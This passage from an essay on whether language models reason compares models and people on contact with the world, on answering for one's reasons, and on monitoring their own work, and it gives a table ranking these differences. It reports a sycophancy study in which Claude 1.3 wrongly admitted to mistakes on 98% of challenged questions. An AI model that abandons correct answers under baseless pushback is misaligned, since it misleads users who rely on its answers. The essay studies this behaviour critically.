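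Quattrociocchi also worked on Loru's comparison of how people and models judge news sources. People explained their ratings with facts, earlier events and their own experience, while the models' explanations reflected patterns in language. Quattrociocchi concludes that models can't form beliefs or check what they write against the world, and that their answers match human ones for unrelated reasons.

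Experience can correct a person's heuristics. Someone who sniffs milk to check whether it has gone off will find out if the rule fails, because the milk will taste bad. A model trained only to predict text is corrected by what people wrote about milk, so its heuristics might fit the way people talk about food better than they fit food itself.

This is less of a problem when the answer doesn't depend on the world. People can add 36 and 59 without ever having handled 36 objects, and the validity of an argument about students depends only on its form. People also reason about things they know only from reading, as historians of ancient Rome do. Many current models can also look at pictures, search the web and run programs. GPT-6 Astra had the results of its experiment but misread them.

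Much of this objection seems to be about knowledge. If the imaginary doctor concludes from the reports that two drugs are dangerous together, a patient might reasonably doubt whether the doctor *knows* this, but that doesn't mean the doctor failed to reason from the reports. Contact with the world matters more directly when the reasoning consists of testing a guess, such as replacing a car battery to see whether the car starts. A model that can't run the test can't complete that kind of reasoning, although it can still suggest what to test.

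### Answering for one's reasons

Philosophers also connect reasoning with the ability to answer for what one says. Wilfrid Sellars argued in *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956) that to say someone knows something is to place them in "the logical space of reasons", where people justify their claims. If someone says that 36 + 59 is 85, we can ask why, and when we point out that they forgot to carry the 1, we expect them to take the answer back.

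Models take answers back too, but sometimes for no good reason. A system that gives way to any objection isn't responding to reasons. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues told models that they didn't think an answer was right and asked whether the model was sure. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

The figure for Claude 1.3 can't be used against current models, because Claude 1.3 is very old. People also give way under pressure. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, participants said which of three lines matched another in length after several actors had all given the same wrong answer. About a third of the participants' responses followed the actors. The useful test for both people and models is whether a good objection changes their answers more often than a bad one does.

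No such test can settle whether a model can be responsible for its answers in the way a person can. Responsibility affects whom we blame when an answer is wrong and what we may ask of them afterwards. But two systems could reach 95 by the same steps even if only one of them were responsible for the result.

### Which verdict each difference affects

The conclusion of the exclusion argument is that a model isn't reasoning *on a particular task*. A difference between humans and models can matter to what kind of thing a model is without supporting that conclusion. The table ranks the differences by how directly they bear on a single answer, most direct first.

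| Difference | What it mainly affects | Does it hold for the best models of 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Several mechanisms at once | One answer | Probably, but people also mix methods |
| Choosing and checking a method | One answer and the capacity | Yes, at least in open-ended work |
| Following a procedure on demand | The capacity | Only when the model can't write out steps |
| Consistency | The capacity | On some easy tasks, while people do worse on others |
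| Keeping a new rule | The whole system | It did in Epoch AI's tests in July |
| Contact with the world | The whole system, and answers that need a test | Less than before, because models can use tools |
| Answering for one's reasons | The whole system | Unclear |

People on both sides of the dispute mix up these levels. Critics do this when they argue that a model can't have reasoned about a syllogism because it won't remember the syllogism tomorrow, and defenders do it when they cite a 17-million-line proof as evidence that a model reasons when it adds two numbers in a single forward pass.

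Monitoring ranks high because it can make a difference even when a person and a model use the same heuristic. Suppose a multiple-choice list contains both 85 and 95, and someone's rough estimate of 36 + 59 only places it between 80 and 100. Both options end in 5, so the last digit no longer settles the answer. A careful person would notice this and do the sum properly, while a careless one would guess. A model might divide its probability between 85 and 95, which would at least reflect the uncertainty. Researchers could then let the model write out its steps and see whether it works out the sum when its first answer is uncertain, and how often it does so compared with people.
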